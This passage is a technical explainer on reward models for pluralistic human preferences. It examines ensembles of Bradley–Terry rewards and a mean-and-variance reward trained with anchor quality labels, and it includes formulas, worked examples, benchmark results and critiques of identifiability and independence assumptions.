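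The researchers trained eight rewards on each of four datasets, all based on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. Ensembles of two to four rewards had a lower calibration error than any single deterministic reward could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six rewards. This comparison favours the ensemble because a deterministic reward can only predict 0% or 100%. In the running example, a deterministic reward's error cannot fall below 0.225, whereas an ordinary reward that predicts 47.4% has no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ensemble is better calibrated than one Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels.

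The ensemble has a different advantage, because developers can train a separate language model with each reward. The system can then show users several answers, or pick a model at random so that its answers vary as people's preferences do. In the paper's examples, the answers selected using different rewards differed mainly in tone and emphasis.

Without annotator identifiers, the ensemble's rewards may not correspond to real people. If half of annotators prefer short answers and half prefer formal ones, the votes may not show whether the same people want both. Ensembles that combine these tastes differently can be equally well calibrated. The method also treats a person's wavering as a fixed preference. In the running example, only 30% of people value A more than B, but rewards that score A higher get 47.4% of the weight. The ensemble can reproduce how often people choose A, but it cannot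 be used to identify which reward suits a given user or to measure how strongly anyone feels.

### A reward with a mean and a variance

A single model can also represent disagreement by predicting a spread of utilities for each response. Fang and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, so that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √( s(A)² + s(B)² ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A 50% vote can then mean that two responses have equal means, and a vote near 50% can mean that their means differ but opinions vary widely. In an ordinary reward model, both cases simply produce a small gap in score.

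Comparisons alone do not determine these means and standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same factor, leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. In the running example, a mean gap of −0.065 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives A 47.4% of the vote, and so does a gap of −0.65 with a standard deviation of 10. A developer could remove this ambiguity by fixing one mean and one standard deviation. But many prompts have only one pair of responses, which provides a single vote share for estimating two means and two standard deviations.

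Fang and colleagues add two coarse quality labels, called anchors, for each response. They record whether its utility exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding them, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding values of Φ⁻¹, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds the first with probability 84.1% and the second with probability 50%. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 1.

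The training objective is L_pref + λ · L_anchor. The first term is cross-entropy on the soft preference labels. The second, weighted by λ, is cross-entropy on whether each response falls below both thresholds, between them or above both.

In the experiments, the quality labels came from an existing reward model or from a DeepSeek model acting as a judge. For models trained on MultiPref, labels from one of the DeepSeek judges raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to 80.4% and lowered the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.167. On HelpSteer3, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 83.8%, and the Brier score fell from 0.168 to 0.141. The gains on PPE-P were smaller. For MultiPref, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 58.2%, still below the 59.3% of an ordinary reward model with soft labels.

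The labels include a strong model's assessment of each response, which the ordinary reward models did not receive. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this extra information rather than from a better-identified variance. Giving an ordinary reward model the same labels would help separate the two explanations.

The variance can make a language model more cautious. Fang and colleagues scored responses by a quantile, r + Φ⁻¹(q) · s, instead of the mean r, where s is the standard deviation. At q = 0.1, a response with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 scores 0.74, while one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1 scores only 0.22. When reward models picked the best of several responses, a separate reward model rated the picks more highly if they were made with lower quantiles.

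In the running example, a normal distribution cannot match both the vote share and the order of the average utilities. If A's mean is higher than B's, the formula gives A more than half the votes, whatever the variances are. To match A's 47.4% share, the model must put A's mean below B's, even though A has the higher average utility. Quality labels from a broad sample of people could pull the means towards the true averages if everyone used the same thresholds, but the model would then predict the votes less well. The experiments used one automated judge at a time, so their labels provide no direct evidence of how people differ.

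The formula also treats a person's utilities for two responses as independent. Suppose people differ in how much they value a joke, with a standard deviation of 5 units, but everyone values one version of it one unit more than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% would choose the better version, but the formula with these variances predicts 56%. Linking answers from the same person could reveal the correlation between the two utilities, but separate variances for each response cannot represent it.
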